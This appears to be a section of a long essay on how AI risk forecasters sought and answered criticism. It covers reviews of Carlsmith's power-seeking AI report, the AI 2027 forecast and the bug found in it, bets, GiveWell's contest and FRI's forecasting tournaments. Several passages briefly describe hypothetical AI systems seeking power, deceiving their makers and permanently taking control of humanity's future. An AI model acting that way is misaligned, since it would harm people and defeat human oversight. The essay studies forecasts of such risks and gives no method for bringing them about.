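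Larks is right about what the contest could measure, because only the foundation's staff can report whether they changed their minds. But a judge who dismisses an essay may have found a flaw in it or may be unable to see past their own assumptions, and the two feel much the same to the judge. Outsiders are useful here even if their choices are no better than the staff's, because an essay that impressed them but not the staff would be worth rereading.

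Under the Future Fund's design, its own staff would say whether their probabilities had moved, and a panel of superforecasters would look for what the staff had missed. This was a good compromise, but the panel would mostly see essays that users of EA and AI safety forums had already upvoted. Outside judges might not have corrected the tendency of Open Philanthropy's prizes to favor reassuring essays. The superforecasters of 2022 expected slower AI progress than the foundation's staff did, so they could well have chosen even more reassuring ones.

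Changing the panel would not have answered Mowshowitz's complaint either. The judges could have answered it by writing down their probabilities before and after reading each of the finalists (the rules promised at least 24) and naming the argument responsible for any change. Open Philanthropy could have published the results without the judges' names and without spending more on prizes.

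## Paid reviews, error bounties and bets

Entrants for the worldview prizes had to argue against a funder's whole outlook on AI. Other organisations and authors have sought criticism of a single piece of work by commissioning reviews, paying readers who found errors, or betting on its predictions.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and invited comments on what he called his "rough, unstable" views. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the version he later published, divides the danger into six steps. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

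1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act well enough to gain real power (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).
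5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control of its future (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six numbers is about 5%.

Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews and published twelve of them, most with Carlsmith's replies. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The other twelve reviewers included several people who worked on AI safety, such as Nate Soares of MIRI, along with four academic philosophers, a computer scientist and a software engineer.

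Their estimates differed widely. Soares put the risk above 77% and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. With six steps, Soares's figure requires an average probability of about 96% per step and Thorstad's requires about 8%. Carlsmith's own average is 61%. Small changes to each step also matter because the probabilities are multiplied together. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps raises his total from 5% to 12%.

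In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% risk estimate was much too low. He and another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, objected to dividing the argument into steps. People who have to give a probability for each of many steps rarely go near 100%, so the product is small even if there are many routes to disaster. Lifland added that the report treats safety as the normal outcome and asks what would have to go wrong, while one could instead ask what would have to go right for catastrophe to become very unlikely.

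In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reason in the note, so the reviews may not have influenced the change. He revised the published paper in 2024, but the changes he listed were new links, including one to the reviews, and a corrected typo.

The reviews made the disagreement clearer. Open Philanthropy published a table of every reviewer's probabilities and main objections, which one reader said made their cruxes easy to see. It later paid Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, whose median estimate was well below Carlsmith's. Evidently, a funder that chooses its reviewers can get strong disagreement if it wants it. But nobody could settle the dispute between Carlsmith and Thorstad over whether 40% was the right probability for step three.

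### AI 2027 and the bug in its forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland later invited criticism of their own work. In April 2025 their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about the near future. In the story, an American company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This AI can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in early 2024. It had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

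Hundreds of people had commented on drafts, including Carlsmith and the skeptic Gary Marcus. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the authors also offered later critics $100 for an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have made them write a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Anyone who disagreed with a forecast could propose a bet.

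The most detailed critique came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, who examined only the model behind the date of the superhuman coder. The simpler version of this model used measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time people need for them. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and the authors thought it would double in about 4.5 months. In one variant, to which Lifland gave a 45% weight, each further doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

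4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In this variant, AI could therefore do tasks of any length after less than four years. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI that began with tasks of one nanosecond would get there on the same day. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already noticed this. In the project's paraphrase, he complained that the model would work for "a sloth with an abacus". The authors answered that a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. This is a fair answer, but someone then has to judge the level of ability at which the acceleration begins, and the data provide little guidance. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements almost equally well. By 2030, the task length was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other.

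titotal also found a plain mistake. The authors assumed that AI was already making AI research 1.1 times as fast and that superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, their code took the geometric mean of the two figures, about 3.1. But a factor of 1 means no help at all, so Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, plus 1, is about 1.9. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 researchers with early AI tools had worked at 0.6 times the speed of researchers with none.

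### What the authors accepted

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but later edited the reply to say that it might be. Their full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, appeared late in 2025. The project had paid the two critics, titotal and Johnson, $500 each. In the time-horizon version of the model, fixing the bug pushed back Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. Addressing everything the critics had raised, along with a few small fixes of the project's own, pushed it back 27 months in total, from August 2027 to November 2029. Most of that change came from the critics' points. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

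The authors accepted several smaller points. They had published a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from their model, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario in a livelier style, had publicly compared new AI systems with the graph. The authors apologised, and later found a bug in the graph's code. They dropped one argument for accelerating progress after titotal showed that, if anything, it supported the opposite conclusion. They also clarified that some dates in a second version of the model were their own estimates, not taken directly from a fitted curve. titotal had wrongly accused them of leaving these estimates out of their write-up, and retracted the accusation when they pointed out the mistake.

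They rejected titotal's larger conclusions. titotal thought that the accelerating curve had almost no support. They agreed that they had argued for it badly, but after more thought they decided that the 45% weight they had given it was too low. When titotal also objected to basing life decisions on such a shaky model, they replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform the economy, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

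### How much was due to critics

In December 2025 the project released a new model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares with the accelerating variant of the old one. With every parameter at Lifland's median value, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. The project attributes the difference of about five years to the following changes, with the origin of each added here.

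| Reason for the later date | Delay | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other revised parameters | about 0.4 years | The authors' new estimates |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years | Partly titotal's bug, otherwise remodelling |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year | Revised projections |
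| Research also needs computing power for experiments | about 1 year | Remodelling |

The two-year item arose because the old model did not properly account for software improvements becoming harder to find, and because it overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research. The bug accounts for about half of the overestimate, so it probably contributed less than one of the five years, similar to the effect of the new data. Most of the delay came from rebuilding the model, although its authors say that titotal's feedback also indirectly influenced this work.

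The causes of the changes in Lifland's and Kokotajlo's personal forecasts are harder to separate. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He attributes this to the corrections to the model and to "downlift", evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In November he moved his median to 2035 because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030 over the same year, as events progressed more slowly than in the scenario.

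Fixing a model's errors doesn't always make its forecast more accurate. In the middle of 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. At 75% of that pace, the "automated coder", a slightly less demanding milestone, would arrive in mid-2027. The August 2027 date from the faulty code may therefore be closer than the November 2029 date from the repaired code. titotal was still right about the code. The error may have cancelled out another one, but nobody could have known that in 2025. Lifland had set his own forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He still does, but the episode has led him to make a smaller adjustment.

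### Bets with skeptics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes two bets that the project confirmed within a few weeks of its public call for bets, which brought many offers. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman-coder milestone by the end of 2028. Lifland's median for this milestone was 2030, so by his estimate the project would probably lose.

The other bet was with Jan Kulveit, who had won a prize in the 2022 criticism contest. It compares AI 2027 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which has held up well. The project wins $800 if AI 2027 proves at least as accurate by April 2028, and Kulveit wins $100 if it doesn't. A panel drawn from three named people and the three best AI systems at the time will decide.

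If *p* is the probability that the project wins, its expected gain in dollars is 800*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = 1/9, or about 11%. Someone in Kokotajlo's position who put the probability at 20% would expect to gain $80, and someone in Kulveit's position who put it at 5% would expect to gain $55. If both men cared only about the money, the bet would therefore show only that Kokotajlo's probability was above 11% and Kulveit's below it, and Kokotajlo could still have thought success unlikely. The colleague who announced the bet called the odds "criminal" and joked that the project was giving Kulveit money.

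The authors complained that most of the offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems improving AI, would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten $100 bets on that question amount to one $1,000 bet, and they don't test the authors' other claims, such as how China would react or whether the AI would deceive its makers. Still, the pattern suggests that many skeptics shared a crux with the authors, namely how soon AI would start to accelerate its own development.

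To test the rest of the scenario, the authors asked for conditional bets of the form "if there is an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, X will happen". Nobody pays if there is no explosion, so the bets separate the question of what would follow an explosion from the question of whether one will happen. But critics of the interest-rate essay had argued that money won in a world transformed by AI may be worthless to the winner, and that problem is worse here because these bets would pay out only in such a world. With stakes of a few hundred dollars, though, the participants are probably risking their reputations more than their money.

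### GiveWell's spreadsheets

GiveWell announced its own contest in September 2022, shortly after the wider EA contest produced the critique of GiveWell's deworming estimate. Arjmand (2022), in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, asked for criticism that could substantially improve how GiveWell allocates funds. GiveWell had published its calculations, and it called cost-effectiveness the single most important input to its recommendations.

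This made it possible to estimate the value of a criticism. Suppose GiveWell rates a programme as ten times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash, and funds anything above eight. If a critic shows that the benefits are 10% smaller than GiveWell thought, the rating falls to nine and the programme still gets its grant. If the critic shows that they are 25% smaller, the rating falls to 7.5 and the money goes elsewhere. The value of the second criticism is the additional good the money does there. No similar calculation was possible for an essay on whether AGI would arrive by 2043, because Open Philanthropy had no published formula connecting that probability to its grants.

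GiveWell received 49 entries and called the contest its most successful attempt so far to get criticism from the public. It had promised at least one first prize and awarded two, along with eight honourable mentions. It also gave $20,000 to the deworming critique, which had inspired the contest and won only $1,000 in the other contest. EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* lists entries on discount rates, on the value of transfers to the poor, and on whether donations to one charity just replace money from elsewhere. According to one entry, the charity GiveDirectly could be 6.7 times as cost-effective as GiveWell thought.

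When GiveWell announced the winners, it had not yet decided which criticisms to adopt or how much they would change its results. It later published a reply to an entry on iron fortification in India and a plan for handling uncertainty in its models, a subject on which Alex Bates had criticised it in the wider contest. These follow-ups show that staff took the criticism seriously, but the clearest estimate of redirected money is the $2 million to $8 million from the deworming critique, which came before the contest.

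### Does it help to have a narrow target?

The response to titotal allows an unusually good comparison between checkable criticism and matters of judgment, because the critic, the authors and the work stayed the same. The authors eventually accepted most of the points that anyone could check by running the code, including the bug, although their first reply didn't address the part of the critique that revealed it. They largely rejected the points that depended on judgment, and they moved further from titotal's view on the accelerating curve. This suggests that criticism has more effect when people can check it. Focusing on a single report isn't enough, since Carlsmith's reviewers and Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the Biological Anchors forecast, did that too, but much of what they disputed was a matter of judgment.

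A checkable criticism isn't necessarily important. The writer Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could make an advanced AI data centre 15–17% more expensive. The AI 2027 team didn't dispute the figure, but replied that the largest AI training runs were growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, 17% is about six weeks of growth. The bug titotal found mattered because the forecast date was very sensitive to the part of the model it affected, and GiveWell's critics could likewise look for the inputs that moved the result most. People who invite only checkable criticism may also end up correcting small errors in a model that is wrong in its basic structure. titotal's main complaint was about the structure of the forecast, which neither a $100 bounty nor a bug fix addresses.

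The bounty for alternative scenarios was meant to draw out a different kind of disagreement, but it was less successful. In one early response, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI 2027 team replied that such shocks were part of the reason their median was later than 2027. If three shocks were independent and each had a 30% chance, there would be a 66% chance of at least one. titotal contributed a scenario called "Slopworld", but said it wasn't a forecast. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said he was disappointed by how little good work had built on AI 2027. The team did write a joint essay with their best-known rivals in November 2025.

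### Who answers an offer of money

The terms of a bounty may put off the critics who disagree most. A person who finds an error for $100 is helping to improve the model, and a person who writes an alternative scenario has accepted that scenarios are worth writing. When payment depends on persuading the authors, critics who share their assumptions are also more likely to be paid. Someone who thinks the whole exercise is misguided and expects a 5% chance of changing the authors' minds can expect $12.50 from a $250 bounty. A fixed fee avoids this problem. Open Philanthropy could publish a review by Thorstad, who put the risk at one in five million, because his review didn't have to convince Carlsmith.

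titotal is a partial counterexample, having been paid despite thinking that the forecast should not be taken seriously. But the money does not seem to have been the motive. titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for it to fail, then changed course because it kept spreading. The critique was almost as long as the write-up it criticised, took up titotal's spare time and earned $500. Likewise, GiveWell's $20,000 award went to work that its recipients had already published. In both cases the payer was rewarding criticism after the fact, which may encourage the next critic but did not produce this one.

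The best argument for paying reviewers is that very few people check a model line by line without pay. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and many published opinions about it. *The practical value of flawed models* drew on experiments with the code and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero, yet missed many of the faults that titotal found. The hundreds of people who read drafts before publication don't appear to have caught the bug either, though many probably never looked at the code. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz offers another explanation, that the AI 2027 team got such a careful critique because it published a wrong answer at length and then listened. The team had also released its code, without which titotal could have disputed the forecast but not found the bug.

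## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put superforecasters, most of whom thought AI catastrophe very unlikely, on the same teams as experts, many of whom were worried, and paid them to persuade each other. It recorded everyone's probabilities before and after. This was more symmetrical than the debate over AI 2027, in which each critic argued with one set of authors, who then decided how much of the criticism to accept.

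The project began in 2021, when the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters, applied for a grant. Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the main risks to humanity. Karger recalls in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that many people cited Ord's figures, but that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group thought.

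### Who took part, and how it worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Of these, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. About 500 people applied, and FRI's staff used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the superforecasters were the outsiders to the AI risk community.

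Everyone had to estimate the chance of two outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included a fall in the population to below 5,000. Participants also answered some of 45 shorter-term questions, on subjects from AI test scores to the price of hydrogen. The work had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
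2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They could then revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

The private forecasts gave FRI a baseline that the essay contests lacked. The order of the next two stages is harder to defend, because each camp deliberated on its own just before meeting the other, which risked group polarization. One participant later wondered whether strong team identities had made both camps more stubborn.

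The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told applicants that they would compete on accuracy and on how persuasive their reasons were. To judge persuasiveness, participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid the winners. FRI also set money aside for accuracy prizes, to be paid in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected result when they state what they really believe.

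The Brier score, a common example, penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 10% instead, they expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

A small payment in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work harder in 2022, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for the distant questions. Participants gave their own unpaid estimate, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and FRI rewarded the closest predictions. Karger and his collaborators had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with checkable answers. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy,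 and both groups did better than people paid for neither.

That result is encouraging, but it depends on the superforecasters being roughly right, which nobody can yet check for the questions about 2100. If a whole group is wrong, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the group's wrong answer.

### The forecasts before and after

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The expert figures for AI come from the AI experts only, and the expert figures for any cause come from all the experts.

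| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, first private forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI, final forecast | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, final forecast | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause, final forecast | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, final forecast | 9% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction caused by AI fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. It narrowed less in relative terms, since the experts' forecast was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times at the end. All of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their forecast. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, after months of hearing from people who were more worried.

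Even the change in the experts' forecasts may not be the result of persuasion. By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and dropouts can lower a median even if nobody changes their mind. If five experts give 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3%. Karger thought that the people who left would mostly not have changed their forecasts much, but he called the dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He also warned against trusting the statistical significance of the shift, and said that news during those months could have caused the shift.

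In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), FRI reported that few minds had changed, even among the most active participants. The later journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that "neither side materially moved the other's views."

### Why the authors were puzzled

The working paper *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) presents the participants' lack of agreement as its most puzzling scientific question. They had money at stake, months to talk and millions of words of argument to read. The ideal reasoners in Aumann's agreement theorem would have treated the other side's confidence as evidence and ended up agreeing.

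Neither general alarmism among the experts nor different expectations about technology explains the eightfold gap in risk estimates well. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, which suggests the experts were not alarmists about everything. The experts did expect advanced AI sooner, with a median date of 2046 compared with the superforecasters' 2060, but that difference is hardly enough to explain the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

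The two groups disagreed more about what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%. Superforecasters also expected regulation and caution to limit the use of dangerous systems. Some teams stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, and one pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. This is a better argument against extinction than against catastrophe, and the two groups were somewhat closer on catastrophe. Neither question covers a world in which AI takes permanent control but leaves most people alive, which many worried experts would count as an existential catastrophe.

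People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger suspects that these estimates reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. Eli Tyre expected double crux to find deeper beliefs of this kind, but this one would be hard to test.

Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because they would never be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. But people who spend time with others who are worried would also overestimate how common worry is, even if they were no more inclined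 than others to seek confirmation. The explanation should also apply equally to superforecasters who had decided that AI was hype.

The disagreement mattered less for spending than one might expect. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war in the closing survey. If the tournament had asked participants to persuade each other about where the next grant should go, instead of about probabilities, the two sides might have found that they already agreed.

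### Complaints from participants

Many participants doubted that they had really debated the question. One said that only about a third of their team had joined the discussion, and that one teammate believed humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one type of exchange, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further.

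Others blamed the format. Damien Laird had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread, and he wanted calls where people could examine each other's assumptions. Another participant, whose dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames, spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Responses often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten their own reasoning.

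Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, although it lasted nearly three months. It covered 59 questions, and he would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it. His one clear success was with someone who thought nobody knew how a machine could understand causes. McCluskey pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they began to think the problem might be solvable. A skeptical participant had the same complaint about the format, but thought the worried participants were the ones with only a superficial knowledge of machine learning.

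Selection was uneven too. One participant believed that FRI had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and another had the impression that the standard was not very strict. A biologist among the experts had nothing to add on AI and admitted to copying the prevailing forecasts. The biologist also could not make the full case on engineered diseases, partly because the rules restricted sharing dangerous information.

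The most serious complaint for the figures themselves is about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. FRI's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. One reader suspected that this had pulled the experts' numbers up towards 5%. A participant who had put extinction at 22% suspected that anchoring had instead held forecasts down, because people took Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the highest respectable estimates and didn't dare to exceed them. Anchoring could have raised some people's forecasts and lowered others'.

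FRI's survey of the public shows how large such effects can be. Several hundred people gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When FRI asked the same people again and showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. This was 600,000 times lower, though they had received no new information about AI. When FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities and probably less suggestible, but FRI had not yet tried the experiment on them when Karger described it in 2024.

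These complaints weaken the claim that the tournament tested the arguments fairly, but they don't show that a better test would have produced agreement. FRI examined that question in a project on AI alone, with 22 participants. For its study of nuclear risk, FRI replaced the long discussion with a survey of 100 experts, because the first and last forecasts in the tournament were so similar.

### Which forecasts came true

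By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and FRI compared the forecasts with the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four questions concerned AI milestones. Three of these were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had also made forecasts about. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

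| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Whatever made AI better at one test also made it better at the others, so multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would count much the same surprise four times.

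Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to FRI's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts tended to expect faster change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Individuals in both groups easily beat members of the public, but they did no better than mechanically predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

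FRI had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. The accuracy score combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so it could have hidden a link that held only for AI. Karger had already given a more basic reason to expect little correlation. FRI had found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-term forecasts, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was right about 2100.

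AI has since passed all four milestones. Leading models score so close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU that the tests no longer separate them. AI now solves open research problems, and mathematicians have made that their test of it. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

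### An error that both camps shared

The typical superforecaster and the typical expert both underestimated the speed of AI progress, whereas most hopes for structured debate assume that each side has something the other lacks. If the two had met halfway on the Olympiad, they would have given a gold medal a chance of about 5%, and if they had adopted the experts' view, 8.6%. Debate was also likely to concentrate on whether the experts expected too much, because the superforecasters thought they did and nobody had a comparable reason to ask whether the experts expected too little.

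The participants' errors are partly excusable. They made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano, who knew the field as well as anyone, had given the gold medal about the same chance as the experts did, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. But the other three results also suggest that the participants' forecasts were too low, and some people, including Yudkowsky, did make higher forecasts.

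The tournament may have failed to recruit some people with more extreme views. Karger thought that the most alarmed experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. At the other extreme, three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and did not expect to enjoy the questions. The persuasion prizes could not fix this, because they rewarded only people who had already agreed to join.

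## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts

Karger and colleagues found that neither side moved the other much in the persuasion tournament, which left open whether better conditions would have produced more agreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with a smaller project about AI alone. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger and paid them to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed.

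In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues consider four possible reasons for the disagreement. The two sides might not have understood each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or they might differ about the longer term. Or the dispute might come from more general beliefs about how the world works, and have little to do with AI.

### Eleven people on each side

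Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had taken part in the tournament and had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to give a probability above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

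The way FRI chose participants made agreement less likely, because the skeptics had presumably heard the case for worry during the tournament and had not been persuaded by it.

The two groups argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. As in the tournament, a permanent AI takeover that most people survived would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project partly because they had shifted some probability to such a takeover.

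The skeptics did more preparation than the concerned participants. FRI asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues do not describe any comparable skeptical reading for the concerned group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, partly because of this extra preparation and partly because the skeptics chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

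Every two weeks each participant had a video call with one person from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view, and then they tried to think of cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, which resembled double crux with a facilitator. Most of the remaining discussion took place on a private forum, where the moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

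The calls and the forum produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each. Participants spent an hour each on four questions. All but one would have an answer by the end of 2030.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
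| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so neither change means much. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

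Most of those six did not credit the skeptics. Three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had moved some probability to takeover, and one gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which sounds like a response to evidence from the discussion. One of the three who mentioned policy also said they had thought harder about regulation than before, which the project may have prompted. FRI had no comparison group of worried experts outside the project over the same two months, so it cannot separate the effect of the project from the effect of the news.

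The two sides also disagreed widely about a less extreme outcome. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the skeptics gave 1%. So they disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

A 2025 article on this work in *Risk Analysis* adds a second study. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, summarize the whole effort as months of structured interaction that yielded little convergence. Scientists who have worked with their rivals seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported some updating. But they usually have new experiments to learn from, which were not possible for questions about the year 2100.

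### Did they understand each other?

Scott Alexander had suggested that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of intermittent discussion wasn't enough to absorb them. The 2023 project is fairly good evidence against this explanation. At the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Members of both groups wrote, for example, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that progress in AI has been very fast.

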